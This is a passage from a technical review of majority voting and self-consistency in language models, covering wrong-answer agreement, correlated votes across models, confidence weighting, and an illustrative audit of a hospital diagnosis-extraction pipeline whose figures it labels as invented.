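Samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed most often, but their votes were no more accurate than those of GPT-4.1 mini. Accepting only answers with high agreement reduced the full model's error rate by four percentage points, from 52% to 48%. The same filter reduced the error rate of the mini model with written reasoning by 14 points.

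Many of the confident errors recurred under different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions that participants put to GPT-4.1, every participant got a wrong answer with high agreement among the samples. Agreement could still save computation. In a simulation, stopping once a consensus formed took 60% fewer samples on average, with the same error rate.

Ding also tested whether the samples agreed because of the content of the options or their positions. For each of 48 questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 with each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The winning answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions with the mini model and 56% with the larger one. Both models chose option D in about 15% of cases, whatever it contained, although it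 was correct in a quarter of them. The fall in accuracy is uncertain with only 48 questions, but the changes in the winning content show that some of the agreement came from the order of the options.

The participants did not record which version of each model they used, and they may have shared code. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found higher agreement at equal accuracy. Some GPQA questions may also have incorrect answer keys. A small follow-up with ten samples per question suggests that models other than GPT-4.1 also agree on wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

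An error rate of 48% among high-agreement answers reflects a test on which the model was wrong about half the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reworded each of a set of financial questions several ways and accepted answers that stayed mostly the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right on about nine in ten of these questions, according to Bahuguna (2026) in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. The filter accepted 90% of all answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would accept 900, of which 60 (about 7%) would be wrong, and reject 100, of which 40 (40%) would be wrong.

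Agreement therefore helps in choosing which answers to check first, but most errors still pass the filter. For 77.7% of the errors that passed in the financial study, the model gave the same wrong answer under every rewording, and a stricter threshold did not remove these errors.

### Harm to most questions and a higher average

Bahuguna's own experiments measured how often voting makes a model less likely to answer a question correctly. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA questions at least 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample:

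| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the losses were mostly small and some of the gains were large. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, 20% of its samples are right and one wrong answer is more common. On the other four, 55% of its samples are right. A single sample is then right 34% of the time on average. With a large vote, accuracy falls from 20% to 0% on the six questions and rises from 55% to 100% on the other four, so the average rises to 40%.

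The headline figure overstates the harm for someone who processes a whole dataset, since the total number of correct answers goes up. For most of the harmed questions, most samples were already wrong. But a person who cares about one particular hard question could be better off with a single sample, and would have no easy way to know. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer from eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and voting over 64 otherwise. This saved samples but did not improve accuracy. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen was right on 52.5% and Llama on only 28.6%.

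These are old, small models, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also written to be plausible, which makes a shared wrong answer more likely. The share of harmed questions would presumably be lower on a task the model mostly gets right.

### Whether wrong agreement needs a special explanation

If each sample is an independent draw, a strong enough tilt towards one wrong answer is sufficient to produce high agreement. Samples in the same set might also agree more than this tilt predicts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated the two possibilities as follows:

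1. They selected the sets of samples in which the vote was wrong and calculated the average agreement.
2. For each of these sets, they used other sets for the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer.
3. They simulated independent votes with those proportions and calculated the average agreement when the simulated vote was wrong.
4. They divided the simulated agreement by the observed agreement.

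A result of 1 means that a fixed tilt on each question explains all of the wrong agreement. On Ding's data, the result was between 0.81 and 0.93 for GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 for AIME, so part of the agreement remained unexplained. The researchers then collected their own samples from five open models, with one prompt format and four sets of 32 votes per question. Here the result was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and test. (Estimating the proportions from only a few sets explains the small excess over 1.)

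The different prompts in Ding's data may account for the gap. Suppose one participant's prompt leads a model to answer 12 in 90% of samples, another's leads it to answer 15 in 90%, and both answers are wrong. Each set has an agreement of 0.9. A simulation that pools the two prompts splits most votes evenly between 12 and 15, so its agreement is about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing the tilt to vary between sets was more than enough to explain the gap on AIME. They could not confirm the cause because the GPT-4.1 data and the new data differ in both model and procedure. Four of the five open models also solved at most 5.4% of the AIME problems, which weakens that comparison.

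Agreement on a wrong answer among repeated samples from one prompt therefore probably needs no explanation beyond independent draws from a model whose probabilities favour that answer. The study does not explain why the probabilities favour it.

### Reasoning and the spread of errors

A model that reasons before it answers makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be more alike. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose written reasoning can be switched on or off. The study compared each model with itself, changing only the reasoning, so differences in training or size could not affect the results.

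The experiment used 1,171 problems from three mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests, with eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Althoubi measured the concentration of errors with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a problem has *n* wrong samples, of which *n*ₐ give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

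$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five samples are wrong and three of them give the same answer while the other two differ, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0 if they all differ. Switching reasoning on raised the average index in every comparison:

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
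| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

On the open-ended mathematics problems, the models also produced fewer distinct answers when they reasoned. The 8B model gave 339 distinct answers across MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without.

These averages have a selection problem. With reasoning, the model solves many of the easier problems, so its remaining errors come from harder ones, where wrong answers may be more alike anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Many of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence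 is mainly that they all go in the same direction. All nine comparisons also come from two related models.

### Why voting helped just as much

One would expect more concentrated errors to make voting less useful. The raw gains on MATH-500 seem to confirm this. Going from one sample to eight added an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models in the wider study (the two Qwen models with reasoning on and two Olmo models), but 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. But the reasoning models started with at least 94.8% of the answers correct, so they had less to gain. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the room left for improvement:

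$$\frac{\mathrm{accuracy}_8-\mathrm{accuracy}_1}{1-\mathrm{accuracy}_1}$$

Qwen3-8B improved from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, which is 31% of the possible improvement, and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, which is 32%. On MATH-500, reasoning and non-reasoning models both achieved 25% of the possible improvement on average. On the other four tests, reasoning models achieved 16% and non-reasoning models 9%.

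Althoubi attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel out. The spread of errors matters only when a minority of samples are correct, as on questions A and B, because a correct majority always wins the vote and the vote is always wrong when no sample is correct. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, including those with none, fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. More concentrated errors weakened voting on the problems they affected, but there were fewer such problems.

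The first half of this explanation has less support than the second. On problems where at least one sample but fewer than half were correct, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the reasoning models had few such problems, so it could be due to chance. Dividing by the room for improvement also treats all remaining errors as equally easy to fix, which they may not be.

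Agreement between samples was somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on the four tests other than MATH-500 was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. Switching a pipeline to a reasoning model may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

If a wrong answer has more votes than the correct one, a natural remedy is to give more weight to the samples in which the model seems more confident. With a weight *w*ᵢ for each of the *m* samples, the rule becomes

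$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

On question B, 100 samples give the correct answer about 40 votes and the leading wrong answer about 50. In a weighted vote, the correct answer beats the leading wrong one if its samples have, on average, more than 1.25 times the weight of the wrong answer's samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the benefit of weighting with an ideal case in which there are two possible answers and correct samples always have twice the weight of wrong ones. The correct answer would then need only a little over a third of the samples to win.

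Real confidence scores fall far short of this. Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes with a plain vote across eight models and five tests, making 280 comparisons. The weights were based on signals such as token probabilities, output length and the number of hedging words, or on a trained combination of six signals. None of the comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

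Weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases, and in the others the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the average gain from weighting was 0.15 points. Weighting also had small effects in the 2022 experiments and in those of Kang and colleagues.

Bahuguna's data suggest a reason. In a new set of 12,672 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the gap in probability between the chosen option letter and the next most likely letter was very large for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But within a single question, the gap did not differ detectably between correct and wrong samples, and a weighted vote has to choose between samples of the same question. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the odds in favour of its letter were typically about 780 million to one. The preceding text seems to have settled the choice by the time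 a model writes the letter.

Whether a higher answer probability counts for or against an answer can also depend on the model and on whether reasoning is on. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, higher probability was associated with correct answers. With reasoning on, Althoubi's fitted combination gave the probability a negative weight, so higher confidence counted against an answer. The 32B model did not show this reversal, so a weighting rule tuned on one model may make results worse on another.

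When the majority vote is wrong, the correct answer is often missing from the samples, so no method that chooses among them can find it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. In the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was correct 57% of the time.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weighted votes by how confidence changed during the reasoning and reports an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting, with the clearest gains on hard mathematics. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each chain of reasoning partway through, has the model write the rest again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. Suppose that on question B the correct answer recurs 80% of the time and the main wrong answer 50%. If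 only recurring answers count, the correct answer wins with a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the wrong one.

These results don't contradict Althoubi's, because neither method was among the seven tested. Althoubi also used only eight samples, open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and weights that needed no extra generation, and did not test discarding low-confidence samples. Together, the results suggest that simple confidence scores add almost nothing to a vote, while signals from the reasoning may help, at least in mathematics.

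### Known and suspected causes

Experiments have isolated only a few sources of shared error, by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

- **Position.** Shuffling the options changed the winning answer in Ding's study, and shuffling database candidates changed accuracy in the entity-linking experiments of Noullet and colleagues.
- **Reasoning.** Switching it on made the remaining errors of the Qwen3 models more alike.
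- **Wording.** Rephrasing a question about Nobel Prize winners removed a correct name from all of Albert-Roulhac's samples, though this is a single example.

A database entry missing from the candidate list is another shared source of error, and one that needs no experiment to establish.

The other explanations are hypotheses. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training. Ding suggests that training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. Chauhan's explanation, that models make default guesses about obscure people, is also a hypothesis. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, in which case the samples agree on the correct answer but are marked wrong.

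### What carries over to labels, links and records

The convergence result applies to any output once a matching rule has sorted the samples into groups. For a record, it applies to each field separately, so more samples bring each field closer to the model's most probable value, even if that value is a default guess.

When the answer is a list, the program votes on each item separately, so the result depends on how often the model includes that item. Suppose each sample has a 60% chance of including an invented medicine and a 40% chance of including a real one, and the program keeps items that appear in more than half of the samples. With eleven samples, the program keeps the invented medicine 75% of the time and the real one 25% of the time. With enough samples, it almost always keeps the invented one and drops the real one.

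The percentages from these studies do not apply in the same way to tasks where the model is given a source text. Apart from the two-label tasks and the mortgage documents, the tests were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions, mostly without a source text. When a model extracts a dose from a doctor's note, the note contains the answer, so the model's errors may be rarer and of a different kind.

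In Althoubi's table, two wrong answers matched in 59% to 77% of cases on the multiple-choice tests, compared with 10% to 26% on AIME, where almost any whole number up to 999 is a possible answer. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since even random errors among three wrong options match a third of the time. But choosing a label or a database candidate is like answering a multiple-choice question, so a vote on a diagnosis code from a short list is probably more exposed to a shared mistake than a vote on a measurement.

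## Checking whether agreement can be trusted

Agreement between samples can be good evidence on one task and poor evidence on another. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per prompt from each of four models. All five samples agreed in 421 of 520 cases, and 9.5% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B was less accurate on graduate-level science questions where its samples agreed most than on those where they agreed least. It is therefore unsafe to copy an agreement threshold from someone else's experiment, and anyone who plans to rely on votes needs to check them against labelled cases from their own task.

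### Measuring the error at each level of agreement

A basic audit has four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred cases at random from the real inputs, and have someone who knows the subject write down the correct answers before seeing the model's.
2. Collect one answer per case at temperature zero, and then the samples, with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples as the final system. Keep the raw text.
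3. Run the parser, the matching rule and the merging rule, and record each output with its agreement.
4. Calculate the error rate at each level of agreement.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to name the main diagnosis in each discharge letter, with five samples per letter. These are invented results for 200 letters:

| Agreement | Letters | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% |
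| 4 of 5 | 35 | 8 | 22.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| 2 of 5 or fewer | 20 | 13 | 65.0% |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more letters for a person:

| Threshold | Letters answered | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 120 (60%) | 5 | 4.2% | 1.8% to 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 155 (77.5%) | 13 | 8.4% | 5.0% to 13.8% |
| 0.6 | 180 (90%) | 23 | 12.8% | 8.7% to 18.4% |
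| None | 200 (100%) | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The last column is the Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that still works when errors are few. If *p* is the observed error rate among *n* answered letters, and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the hospital can tolerate errors in 10% of the diagnoses it stores. At a threshold of 0.8, the estimated error rate is 8.4%, but the true rate could be almost 14%. The audit therefore supports only a threshold of 1.0, where the whole interval is below 10% and the model answers 60% of the letters. If the error rate at 0.8 stayed at 8.4%, the hospital would need about 1,300 answered letters to show that this threshold is acceptable, which means labelling about 1,700.

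The lower threshold also calls for caution because moving from 1.0 to 0.8 adds 35 letters, 23% of which are wrong. The average error rate looks tolerable only because it includes the unanimous letters, which are wrong less often. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as having a person check the letter, the model should answer only in agreement bands with an error rate below 10%, whatever the average is.

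The interval has to be based on the number of letters, not the number of samples. Five samples for each of 200 letters give 1,000 outputs, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model's accuracy. In Zhang and Martinez (2025), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference. Treating the ten judgements as independent would typically have made the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

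Error rates are also worth calculating separately for each label, because an average over both labels can hide a high error rate on one of them. In the same study, a small Gemma model accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers it had to judge, so a vote over its judgments would generally accept even more of them.

As with the cut-off of a matching rule, the final error rate should come from cases that played no role in choosing the threshold.

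### Comparing the vote with one answer at temperature zero

Suppose the temperature-zero answer is right for 158 letters and the vote is right for 164, a gain of three points. The vote corrected 16 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong. Under McNemar's test, the standard check for such pairs, this gain may well be luck, because 26 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 10 about a third of the time.

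Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, made the same comparison with small models, five samples and 200 mathematics problems per row. These are three of their eight results:

| Model and test | Temperature zero | Vote | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, school word problems | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, school word problems | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
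| Qwen 2.5 0.5B in 4-bit form, competition mathematics | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Reporting accuracy alone is not enough. In the second row, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but the vote changed whether more than a fifth of the answers were correct. In the third row, the vote made 14 correct answers wrong and corrected 8 wrong ones, so the loss could be due to chance. The gain in the first row is harder to attribute to chance.

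### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

The hospital should recheck the label before blaming the system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions that had gone through several stages of review, yet one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)".

If the label is right, a person can read the raw samples and redo the steps by hand:

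1. If the correct answer is in none of the samples, merging cannot help by selection. The model does not produce the answer, or the input lacks the information.
2. If the answer is there, read all the samples by hand and run the usual matching and merging rules on the result. If the output is now correct, the parser was at fault.
3. If it is still wrong, group the answers by hand as well. If the output is now correct, the matching rule was at fault.
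4. If the correct answer has the most votes in these groups, or ties for the most, but the program returns another, the merging rule is at fault.
5. If the correct answer is present but another has more votes, the model's preference is at fault.

For a record or a list, the same steps apply to each field or item. Suppose the 36 wrong diagnoses divide like this:

| Cause | Letters |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in no sample | 15 |
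| Correct diagnosis outvoted | 10 |
| Matching rule | 5 |
| Parser | 4 |
| Merging rule | 2 |

One of the five matching errors had an agreement of 1.0. Two samples gave "type 2 diabetes", and the others gave "type 1 diabetes", "diabetes type 1" and "T1DM". The program put all five in one group and returned the most common wording, "type 2 diabetes", although three samples had given the correct diagnosis, type 1. In the two merging errors, the correct diagnosis tied for first place, and the program returned the other diagnosis because it had counted that one first.

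Fixing the parser and the two rules could reduce the errors from 36 to 25 without another request to the model. The hospital should then reprocess all 200 letters from the stored samples, because a new matching rule can break correct results and changes the agreement scores.

When voting replaced a correct temperature-zero answer with a wrong one, Yang and colleagues found that the correct answer was among the five samples but outvoted in 42% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. In 80% to 90% of cases, the winner had at most two votes. They conclude that drawing more samples is not the obvious solution. That may be premature, since a lead of two votes to one is weak evidence of which answer the model gives more often. Drawing 50 more samples for each of the ten outvoted letters would take 500 requests and show whether the winning answer really is the more frequent one.

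One way to check agreement is to compare the reasoning behind the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranged several written solutions in a tree and had another model judge the next few steps at each point where they diverged. This beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. When the majority was wrong but some solution was right, the method found the right answer to 65% of the school word problems and 82% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The study used models with three to eight billion parameters. The method needs written reasoning, so it can't be used when the samples contain only a code.

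### Changing the prompt between samples

Ding's shuffle test showed that some agreement depends on the order of the options, and shuffling them for each sample requires no extra sampling. Rewording the question is a similar test, but in the financial study, most of the errors it missed stayed the same under every rewording.

Stronger disturbances expose more errors, but they also discard correct answers. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) placed an unrelated question and answer before the real question. Gemma 2 2B was right in 94.3% of the answers it still gave, compared with 75.2% of those left when it abstained over disagreement among ordinary samples. But it kept only 56.4% of the correct answers it could have given, compared with 85.3% with ordinary samples. A changed answer is therefore a reason to check again, but it doesn't prove an error.

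### How much several correlated votes are worth

Different models may have different blind spots, so pooling their votes is a natural remedy for a shared mistake. How well it works depends on whether the models err on the same cases. Suppose each of *k* models is right with probability *p*, and the correlation between the results of any two models is ρ. The variance of the share of correct votes then combines *k* variances of *p*(1 − *p*) and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives

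$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

For independent votes the factor in brackets would be 1. The *k* correlated votes therefore give an average as stable as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation ρ between votes is 0, *k* votes count as *k* independent votes, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. As *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.4, even a thousand models count as at most 2.5 independent votes.

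An audit can measure the correlation between models' errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four of the same cases. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, and the two votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven developers that labelled how two sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On three sets of 1,000 items, the vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on one set and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the others. Even when all nine models agreed, only 90.9% of the labels on the first set were right. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or with a statistical model of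 each voter's errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Human readers disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The formula describes how stable an average is and does not predict how accurate the winning answer will be. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula is exact for raw error rates only when the models' errors have equal variance, so it is not exact for a team of one strong model and several weak ones. The correlation also has to be calculated from the models' errors, because accurate models agree whenever they are right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.52 among five models, but it uses their labels instead of their errors, so part of the correlation may come from models agreeing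 on correct answers.

Repeated samples from one model are usually worth even less. In Zhang and Martinez's tests, the correlations on one benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The judgements are correlated across cases because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

### When pooling models pays

Two studies seem to disagree about whether votes across models help. Till and colleagues tested a method they call consortium voting on 11 question sets, with teams drawn from a pool of 15 models. They took 40 answers to each question, either all from one model or split evenly across a team. For 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the team's accuracy was on average 1.3% higher than that of its best member voting alone, and 3.7% higher than that of its median member. The team beat its best member in 92% of cases,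 and it often cost less because cheaper members handled some of the requests. But the 586 teams share the same few models, so their results are much weaker evidence than 586 independent tests would be.

Manrique and colleagues took one answer from each of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help. This is true for anyone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 0.746.

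They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The studies' results probably differ mostly because of which models voted. The Colombian panel gave equal votes to models with accuracies of 0.577 and 0.905, while Till and colleagues found the most reliable gains in teams of models of similar strength. They also warn that several models that make the same mistake can outvote a single expert model. If one model is clearly the most accurate on labelled cases, it should answer alone, but if the best few score about the same, their vote is worth testing.

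### Asking a second model only in doubtful cases

A second model doesn't have to be used in every case. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers from one model and measured how much they disagreed. The method accepted the answer if disagreement was low and flagged it as a hallucination if disagreement was high. It drew ten answers from a second model only when disagreement fell in between, then checked whether they matched the first model's. The thresholds were set on 400 questions and also worked well on different ones.

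The saving was modest, because the second model still had to see between 72% and 86.5% of the questions to keep 95% of the improvement in error detection. Keeping 70% of the improvement took about 40% to 49% of the questions. The models are now old, but newer ones would not remove a weakness in the design. If the first model repeats the same wrong answer every time, that answer counts as safe and never reaches the second model. Tan and colleagues' cross-model detector, which reads a second model's internal activations, is meant to catch those errors. A simpler precaution is to send a random share of the unanimous cases to the second model or to a person.

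When a model's five samples disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked it again and told it to reason step by step. They report that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, which is exactly the score if all 61 wrong answers among the disagreements became right and no other answers changed. A perfect record is hard to believe and may come from the scoring, so the result is poor evidence for the method.

### Checking against something outside the model

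A lookup or search does not depend on what the model learned, so it can catch errors that every sample shares. When Manrique and colleagues had the models answer legal questions in free text, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. Some of the others did not exist, which a lookup in a legal database can detect. The rest were real but were the wrong source, and a person has to read them to find that error.

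For extraction, the prompt can require a quotation for every field. If the model gives "warfarin 5 mg", it must also copy the supporting words from the letter, and the program searches the letter for them. A quotation that isn't there exposes an invented drug, even if all five samples contain the drug. Finding the quotation is weaker evidence that the field is correct, since "warfarin 5 mg" also occurs in "we stopped warfarin 5 mg". The program should keep the whole sentence so that a reviewer can check it in a few seconds.

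### What abstention costs

Altinisik and colleagues let several models abstain on trivia questions when their samples disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions, first for the ordinary model and then with abstention:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 13.7 | 0.4 |
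| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 1.0 |

Abstention halved the errors of Gemma 2 9B with little loss of answers. With abstention, Qwen made almost no errors but answered only about one question in six. The researchers observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own samples agreed, so part of the loss of answers comes from poor matching rather than real disagreement. A better matching rule might recover many of those answers.

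The harm from abstaining also depends on whether anyone reviews the unanswered cases. If a person reads the 80 letters that the hospital's model leaves unanswered, recovering a lost correct answer takes a few minutes. Otherwise, the database has 80 empty fields that its users may misread.

### How many samples to pay for

Taking a fixed number of samples is simple, but it uses as many samples on easy cases as on hard ones. With five samples, a program can stop as soon as one answer has three votes, because the remaining samples can't change the winner. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, stopping early takes 3.3 samples on average. But three votes out of three are not the same evidence as five out of five, so the hospital would have to repeat its audit with the new stopping rule before using a threshold.

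Other rules stop once further samples are unlikely to change the result. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the model's confidence, cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five reasoning tests, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, report savings of up to 70% on school word problems without a loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) surveys earlier stopping rules, some of which come with a statistical guarantee that the answer is the model's most common one, but not that it is correct.

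*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that when a provider draws the samples and charges for each, a dishonest one can inflate the number of samples while making each look necessary under the stopping rule.

A program can also begin with one temperature-zero answer and hold a vote only when that answer looks doubtful. If a share *q* of cases goes to a vote, and the first answer counts as one of the *N* votes, the average cost per case is

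$$C=1+(N-1)\,q$$

With five votes and a fifth of the cases in doubt, this takes an average of 1.8 requests per case instead of 5. Yang and colleagues studied small models, judging doubt from the model's token probabilities and simple features of the question, and saved between 36% and 79% of the computation. They estimate that this kept about 98% of the full vote's accuracy, but the data are also compatible with keeping only 76% to 86%.

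The money spent on voting could often be better used elsewhere. In the invented audit, voting took 800 more requests than single answers and produced six more correct diagnoses, or one for every 133 extra requests. LELA's accuracy stopped rising after about three samples, so ten samples may cost more without improving accuracy. For the same budget, the hospital could send each letter once to a model that costs five times as much per request. A stronger model might also find some of the 15 diagnoses that appeared in none of the samples.

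If those diagnoses depend on facts missing from the prompt, retrieval is the better choice. Three of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian study depended on a document the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training, and voting cannot supply either.

A single answer from a stronger model has no agreement score, so the hospital should compare that model's error rate with the error rate of the voted answers at the threshold it plans to use, and include the cost of the letters that go to a person. Running each alternative once over the 200 labelled letters takes only 200 requests.
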